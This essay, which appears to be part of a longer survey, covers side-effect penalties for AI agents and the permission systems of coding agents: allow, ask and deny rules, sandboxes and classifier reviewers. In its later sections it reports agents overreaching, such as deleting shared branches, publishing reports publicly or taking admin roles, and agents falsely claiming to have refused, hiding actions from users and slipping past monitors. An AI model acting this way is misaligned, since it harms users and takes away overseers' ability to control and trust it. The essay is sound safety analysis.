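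The agent therefore also needs a default for the chance that an effect can be reversed. If it assumes the lowest plausible chance, it may treat every novel effect as irreversible, and the rule then forbids any effect whose size exceeds the gain. If it assumes the highest plausible chance, the penalty disappears and the rule becomes default-allow.

The published methods also contain such defaults. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent started by treating every state as unreachable from every other and revised this as it observed transitions. It therefore treated an effect as irreversible until it had found a way back. But the same assumption meant the agent wasn't penalized for losing access to a state it had never learned to reach, because that state counted as unreachable both before and after the effect.

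Attainable utility preservation relies on a value network to estimate unfamiliar effects. Kang and colleagues found that some networks drift towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs. If value networks do the same, the values for acting and for doing nothing could both approach that constant. The penalty would then shrink with the difference between them, and the agent would be least cautious about the effects it knew least about. Nobody appears to have tested this in SafeLife.

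What an agent learns about undoing its actions may still generalise better than what it learns about people's values. A robot that has put back a hundred boxes has good reason to expect that it can put back the next one, whoever owns it, but much less reason to expect that the owner won't mind the robot moving the box.

### Trivial losses and harmful reversible acts

Many irreversible changes don't matter. Tearing open an envelope and burning a match are both irreversible, but a household robot that avoided such things would be little use. The rule handles these cases by counting them as small. But if size means the amount of physical change, burning a heap of leaves is larger than burning a one-page will. If size means importance, someone has to tell the agent how important an unfamiliar thing is, which is the information it lacked in the first place.

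Some reversible acts are harmful. If the robot locks its owner in the bathroom for an hour and then opens the door, the rule assigns almost no penalty because the door is back as it was, even though the owner has lost an hour. The revertible features in Zhang and colleagues' method have the same weakness.

Repetition makes this worse. A robot that moves its owner's glasses every morning incurs a penalty of 0.05 each time, which is worth it if the move saves the robot a few seconds. The penalties add up to about 18 after a year, but the robot never compares that total with anything.

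### Adding up small effects

The way an engineer divides a task into effects can also change whether the rule allows it. Suppose a robot could move 20 unknown boxes for a total gain of 2, and each box has an independent 0.95 chance of being put back correctly. If each move counts as a separate effect of size 1, the penalties add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the robot may go ahead. If all the moves count as a single effect of size 20, the chance of restoring every box is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The penalty is then about 20 × 0.64 = 12.8, and the rule forbids the move.

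Adding up the separate penalties seems more sensible here, because on average only one box ends up in the wrong place. Adding them would be a mistake if the boxes together blocked a fire exit, or if the owner could remember where one box belonged but not where all twenty did.

Relative reachability has a different problem with accumulation. With the stepwise baseline and γ = 1, breaking the first vase puts half of all states out of reach, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking the second halves the reachable states again, for a penalty of 1/4, and by the tenth the penalty is about 0.001. The measure penalises the agent for each vase, but after nine the penalty is so small that it gives the agent almost no reason to spare the tenth.

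### What size is measured in

The halving also means that breaking a vase carries the same penalty as breaking a violin. If each is either whole or broken, and nothing else has changed, breaking either one makes half of all states unreachable. The penalty depends on how the agent describes the world as well. Toppling a row of forty dominoes has a penalty of 1/2 if the agent records the row as one object, and almost 1 if it records each domino separately.

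Attainable utility preservation divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, so multiplying all of those goals' rewards by ten doesn't change the penalty. But the penalty is still weighed against task reward, so if an engineer multiplies task reward by ten, λ has to rise tenfold to keep the same balance. In Turner and colleagues' 2019 grids, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty for finishing the task was therefore λ, and no agent with λ above 1 finished it.

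*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) says that a major issue for research on side effects is the difficulty of defining a measure that works across many settings. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn which states matter more. An agent could then weigh the violin and the vase differently, but only if the feedback had covered violins.

### Severity classes and limits on lost work

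People may find it easier to sort side effects into a few classes than to give each one a size. In their experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues give mild side effects a penalty of 5 and severe ones a penalty of 10. The agent can learn these classes only from feedback that distinguishes them. It can't tell mild from severe if a person rejects every action with a side effect, and it never learns about the mild ones if the person rejects only actions with severe ones.

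They also avoid converting side effects into points of task reward, since the side effect might be measured by the cost of cleaning a rug and the reward by the time taken to push a box. Instead, the user sets a *slack*, the most task value the agent may give up. The agent finds the highest task value it could achieve, then looks for the policy with the lowest side-effect penalty among those that fall short of that value by no more than the slack.

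To calculate the smallest slack that avoids every known side effect, their algorithm does the following:

1. Find the value of the best policy for the task.
2. Disable every action that has a side effect.
3. Find the value of the best remaining policy.
4. Return the difference, or infinity if no policy can complete the task.

In the laundry example, the direct route takes 6 seconds and the detour 10, so the smallest slack is 4 seconds. An owner who can spare only 3 seconds would have to accept some damage unless another route took 9 seconds or less.

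Slack limits how much useful work the agent can give up to be cautious, which helps when its guesses about the size of side effects are poor. The limit doesn't depend on what the agent gains from that caution. In one of the paper's examples, giving up half of the task's value avoids all side effects, while giving up a quarter leaves an expected penalty of 3. Many users would prefer the second option, but the algorithm returns the first.

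A slack also guarantees a minimum task value, however much damage that causes. Suppose a task is worth 10 points, the slack is 3, and the only way to earn at least 7 is to delete the unknown archive. The agent deletes it, even if the penalty is 1,000. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and an agent can't be sure that a novel effect belongs in that group.

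### Marking parts of the state as delicate

The size of some changes is hard to measure. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the state, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Their method removes the agent's incentive to use a delicate part as a means to an end, rather than penalising changes to it.

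The agent first estimates how the delicate part would develop under some default behaviour. It then evaluates its plans as if the delicate part would develop that way whatever the agent did, so changing the delicate part does not improve a plan's score.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is delicate, the agent evaluates the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

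This protects the dominoes only when knocking them down would be a means to the robot's goal. If the row blocks the hall, the robot gains nothing in its calculation by knocking it down, so it goes around. If the robot can drive straight through, flattening the dominoes is a by-product. The direct route takes 6 seconds even in a calculation where the dominoes stay upright, so the robot takes it and flattens them.

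Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to do harm. They tested the method on a simulated article recommender, with users' preferences marked as delicate. The method slowed the change in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. In this simulation, people became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences.

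Someone also has to decide which features are delicate, which the researchers describe as a complicated ethical decision. A feature that nobody marks gets no protection. An engineer could mark every unfamiliar feature as delicate, but the agent would then need to predict how each one would develop by default.

### Software agents and irreversible actions

Software agents make some of these estimates easier, because they act through a limited set of tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) considers language-model agents whose instructions may change while they work, and sorts their actions into four classes:

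- actions that change nothing, such as reading a file
- actions with an exact inverse, such as renaming a file
- actions that the agent can only compensate for, such as making a booking with a cancellation fee
- actions that it can't compensate for, such as sending a private document to a stranger

Once an agent has taken an action from either of the last two classes, a better model or prompt can't undo the harm. According to the paper, only changes to the tools can reduce such harm, for example by making actions reversible by default or leaving irreversible steps until last. If 90 per cent of a task's actions cause no such harm, a run of 50 actions should include at least five that do.

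This suggests that engineers can respond to the problem of guessing by making actions easier to undo. If a tool moves files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, every file is more likely to be recoverable, including files that nobody foresaw. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also sorts agents' actions by reversibility and cites relative reachability as earlier work. A product that asks for confirmation before irreversible actions relies on the same kind of sorting, and it needs a default for any tool that nobody has classified.

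Assigning a class to a whole tool can also be too coarse. Overwriting a file can be reversed exactly only if somebody kept the old version, so the same command may belong to different classes on different computers.

An agent may take an action even when it knows the action is irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether language-model agents recognise when not to act, and checks both their actions and their final messages. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused, so they would have seemed cautious to anyone who read only their messages.

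Reversibility can also encourage agents to act. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated some of its tests on 13 agents, replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one. In one test condition, four agents acted more often, by 21 to 44 percentage points. A graded default would recommend the same shift. But in another condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user they had done so in at most half of the runs where they acted.

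An owner can't ask the agent to reverse a change they don't know about. Suppose the robot has a 0.95 chance of putting the unknown box back correctly once the owner complains, but the owner learns of the move only half the time and the robot never puts the box back unasked. The chance that the move is undone is then 0.475, and the penalty rises from 0.05 to 0.525.

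## Permission rules for language-model agents

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a software project. The agent listed the branches on a shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. No one had told the agent whether it could delete the shared branches.

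A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, such as a command to run or an edit to a file, and an ordinary program carries it out. Developers can therefore set a default for unforeseen actions either by training the model to write different tool calls or by having the program check each call before running it.

### Allow, ask and deny

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks tool calls against three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a call through, an ask rule makes the program ask the user for approval first, and a deny rule blocks the call. A team might allow the command that runs its tests, require approval for any call that publishes code, and deny commands that delete cloud storage.

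As Anthropic explains, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A narrow rule has no priority over a broad one. If a team denies every command for a cloud service, it can't make an exception for the harmless command that lists files. Docker's agent software, according to the company's *Permissions*, checks allow rules before ask rules, so a call that matches both would run there but prompt the user in Claude Code.

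No team can write a rule for every command. When no rule matches, the outcome depends on which *permission mode* the user has chosen. These are four of the modes in Anthropic's *Permission modes*:

| Mode | A call that no rule covers |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| Auto | A second model, the *classifier*, allows or blocks it |
| Don't ask | Claude Code denies it |
| Bypass permissions | Claude Code carries it out |

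The "don't ask" mode is default-deny, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, and the "bypass permissions" mode is default-allow. There are exceptions to both. Most calls that only read files go through in every mode, and a few very destructive commands normally need approval even in "bypass permissions" mode.

Manual mode leaves the decision to whoever answers the permission prompt, but sometimes nobody is there to answer. When a script starts Claude Code without choosing a mode, the session begins in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged another way to approve it.

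### A boundary around the project

The permission rules for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, depend more on what an action can reach than on what kind of action it is. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands in a *sandbox*, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces. Under the usual settings, commands can change files only in the project's folder and temporary folders, and they can't access the network. Codex works within these limits without asking and needs approval to go beyond them.

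A sandbox applies default-allow to an unfamiliar command's actions inside its boundary and default-deny to those outside it, without anyone having to recognise the command. Rules that match a command's text are less dependable because they can miss the same program called in another form. For this reason, Anthropic warns that its own command rules are not a security boundary, and it recommends sandboxing where a restriction has to hold. Claude Code has a sandbox that works alongside its permission modes.

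Codex users also choose when the agent should ask. OpenAI describes three common policies:

- **Untrusted.** Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set.
- **On request.** Codex asks only when it needs to leave the sandbox.
- **Never.** Codex doesn't ask, but the sandbox still limits it unless the user has removed that as well.

A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, so an agent could ruin a whole project without leaving the sandbox. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on people being able to undo such damage. OpenAI recommends letting Codex edit freely in folders under *version control*, which keeps earlier versions of files, and starting with read-only access in other folders. Codex can't write to the folder that holds the version history, so it can't easily destroy the record needed to undo its edits. Anthropic lets edits inside the project skip the classifier because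 people can review them through version control.

This graded default measures reversibility once for a whole folder instead of once for each action. It fails for work not yet saved to the version history, so Claude Code checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it and passes the result to the classifier.

### Approval fatigue

If a program asks permission for everything, people may stop reading the prompts. Anthropic calls this *approval fatigue*. It reports that users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts and gave each prompt less attention as they saw more of them.

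A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if 93 prompts in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 93 of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97 per cent and reports an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

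Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At that lower rate, someone who chose Manual mode to get default-deny would have something close to default-allow, though the agent would still stop to ask permission.

The testers had none of their own work at stake, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. But the planted command was obviously dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like sensible problem-solving. When participants in Yan's study set their own rules, they likewise approved most of the unrequested actions the agent carried out.

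Tired users also change the rules. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules covered an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives, so allowing it amounts to allowing almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions.

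Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report the same habits at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python" and others removed the sandbox altogether. A default that is too strict for daily work can therefore lead users to grant permanent permissions far broader than any single command needs.

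Asking for permission less often should help people catch dangerous commands. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced the number of prompts by 84 per cent. Suppose a session would have produced 100 prompts, the last of them for a dangerous command. A person who behaved like the testers would have about a 5 per cent chance of refusing it. If the sandbox removes 84 harmless prompts, the dangerous command comes sixteenth, and the chance might be nearer 17 per cent. That is still poor, and it assumes that the dangerous command crosses the sandbox's boundary, since a command that stays inside produces no prompt.

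People may also judge permission requests better when they get fewer, larger ones. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission prompts. Some users may have rejected a plan because they wanted a different design, not because they noticed a danger.

### Letting a second model answer

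In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's later documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and in one code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. In October the company announced that most of its Claude apps would follow.

Calls that only read and edits inside the project mostly go through without review. For most other calls, Anthropic's engineers built a check with two stages:

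1. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter flags a call, the classifier considers it again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers withhold the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, and the results of earlier calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. They also tried withholding the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous calls, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

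The classifier's instructions come close to default-deny. Whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. But the classifier starts from a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, disabling security logs or changing shared resources the agent didn't create. A harm that fits none of these descriptions might well get through, much as Turner's whitelist missed harms outside its categories.

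The rules for cases where the classifier lacks a fact don't all use the same default. If the classifier can't tell which files a sweeping delete command would remove, it blocks the command until the exact location is clear. If it doesn't know whether a code repository is public, it doesn't block an upload for that reason alone and judges the content by its other rules. Under a catch-all rule for deletions that no other rule covers, the agent may not delete a stored resource that it didn't create in the session unless the user has named it. The agent can delete jobs it started itself, so the default depends partly on what existed before the agent started work.

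A user can clear a blocked action by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite. The approval normally covers only that one action, but in Zhang and colleagues' method, a feature stays free once the user has cleared it. Some approvals in Manual mode also last. Choosing "don't ask again" for a command may permit it in every future session on the same project.

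### Errors in both directions

Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work to measure how often it blocked actions needlessly. To measure how often it missed dangerous actions, Anthropic used 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached and an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching calls allowed |
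|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true figure behind the 17 per cent could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

The second stage gives up some safety to save useful work, and the balance between the two depends on how common dangerous calls are. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 calls, the second stage then allows about 10 more dangerous calls and about 8,100 more harmless ones, or roughly 780 harmless calls for each dangerous one. If a needless block wastes a minute, the second stage is worthwhile only if an average dangerous call does less than about 13 hours' worth of damage. Deleting a shared branch might do less than that, but deleting a production database would do far more.

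A needless block does little harm because it doesn't end the session. Claude receives a reason and usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limit matters because the classifier could miss a dangerous call on any new attempt. If it had an independent 17 per cent chance of missing each dangerous call, an agent that made three attempts would get at least one through 43 per cent of the time. The figure may be lower in practice because the attempts would resemble one another. Each block also comes with an instruction not to look for a way around it.

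In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't mentioned overwriting the shared history. The engineers tried rewording the instructions, but every fix they found caused more problems than it solved.

Auto mode did much better than the paid testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89 per cent. Testers caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice fits these results if people review a few such changes attentively, which isn't what the testers were doing.

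Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and the percentages depend on how many milder sessions were flagged. If each mode had 63 harmful sessions, but 1,000 sessions were flagged with manual approval and 2,600 in auto mode, the percentages would be the same.

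Needless blocks alone could explain a figure that Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. One customer's team found that roughly 10 per cent of its sessions included a block. At a needless-block rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10 per cent chance of at least one block.

### Codex's reviewer

OpenAI's counterpart, Auto-review, checks only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as requests to leave the sandbox. Its default explicitly depends on the level of risk. The reviewer may allow low-risk and medium-risk actions, requires enough evidence that the user authorised high-risk ones, and denies critical ones. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action doesn't run. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the main targets as leaks of private data, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security,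 and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible harm.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the saving with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times instead of 3. The sandbox accounted for most of the actions that nobody had to approve, as it did in Claude Code.

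The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had approved. Some of its refusals may still have been right, because people approve nearly everything. It missed 9.7 per cent of artificial cases of overreach. Claude Code's classifier missed 17 per cent of real cases, but the two rates can't be compared directly because the companies tested different things.

### Norms written for the model

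Developers also try to train models to write fewer dangerous tool calls. OpenAI (2025) describes the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec. One mistake it describes is an assistant deleting every file when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. It should take extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

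OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects agents to fill in details their instructions leave out while carefully controlling real-world side effects. This too amounts to a graded default. An agent may take a step nobody mentioned, but it should be more cautious if the step is hard to undo or rests on a guess. In the opening example, the agent could list the shared branches without asking but should check before deleting them.

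The Model Spec also contains a narrow default-deny rule. If two of its highest-level principles conflict, the model should "default to inaction". This rule is open to Massacci's objection.

The product a model runs in can change how often it asks clarifying questions, whatever its training. In auto mode, Claude Code nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions rely on it. This interrupts the user less, but Claude guesses more often about what the user wants, and the classifier has to catch the bad guesses.

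### Whether models keep to unstated limits

OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Anthropic's incident log contains cases of Claude deleting shared branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempting changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to help and went further than the user intended.

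More recent cases follow the same pattern. Anthropic describes three that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public site.
- During a long session, it tried to shut down processes on a large scale and delete resources that other people's training runs were using.
- A user asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude reached for a role with full administrative control.

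In each case, a person would probably have said no if Claude had asked, yet no instruction had ruled the action out.

These cases show that capable models still overreach, but not how often. The 7 denials in OpenAI's 10,000 actions don't give a reliable rate either. They may include harmless requests, and they leave out dangerous requests that the reviewer approved and anything harmful that Codex did inside the sandbox.

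### Which defaults the model has learned

An owner who relies on one of these defaults needs to know what would happen if the model ignored it.

| Default | Does the agent's model learn it? | Does something outside enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, ask and deny rules | No | Yes, the program that carries out tool calls |
| Sandbox | No | Yes, the operating system |
| Classifier or reviewer | No | Yes, but by another model's judgement |
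| Model Spec | Yes, through training | No |
| Limits the user states in conversation | No, the model reads them | Only if a classifier reads them too |

In Anthropic's Claude Code, instructions in a prompt influence what Claude tries to do, but they don't change what the permission rules allow. If a user in auto mode tells Claude not to push (upload) its changes, the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the restriction may be lost if Claude Code removes the user's message when it shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

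Learned defaults matter most where no outside check applies. Codex's reviewer never receives the 93 per cent of actions that stay inside the sandbox, so only training restrains the model there. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model deliberately hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or write a harmless-looking request to leave it. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk, including checks on the model's written reasoning.
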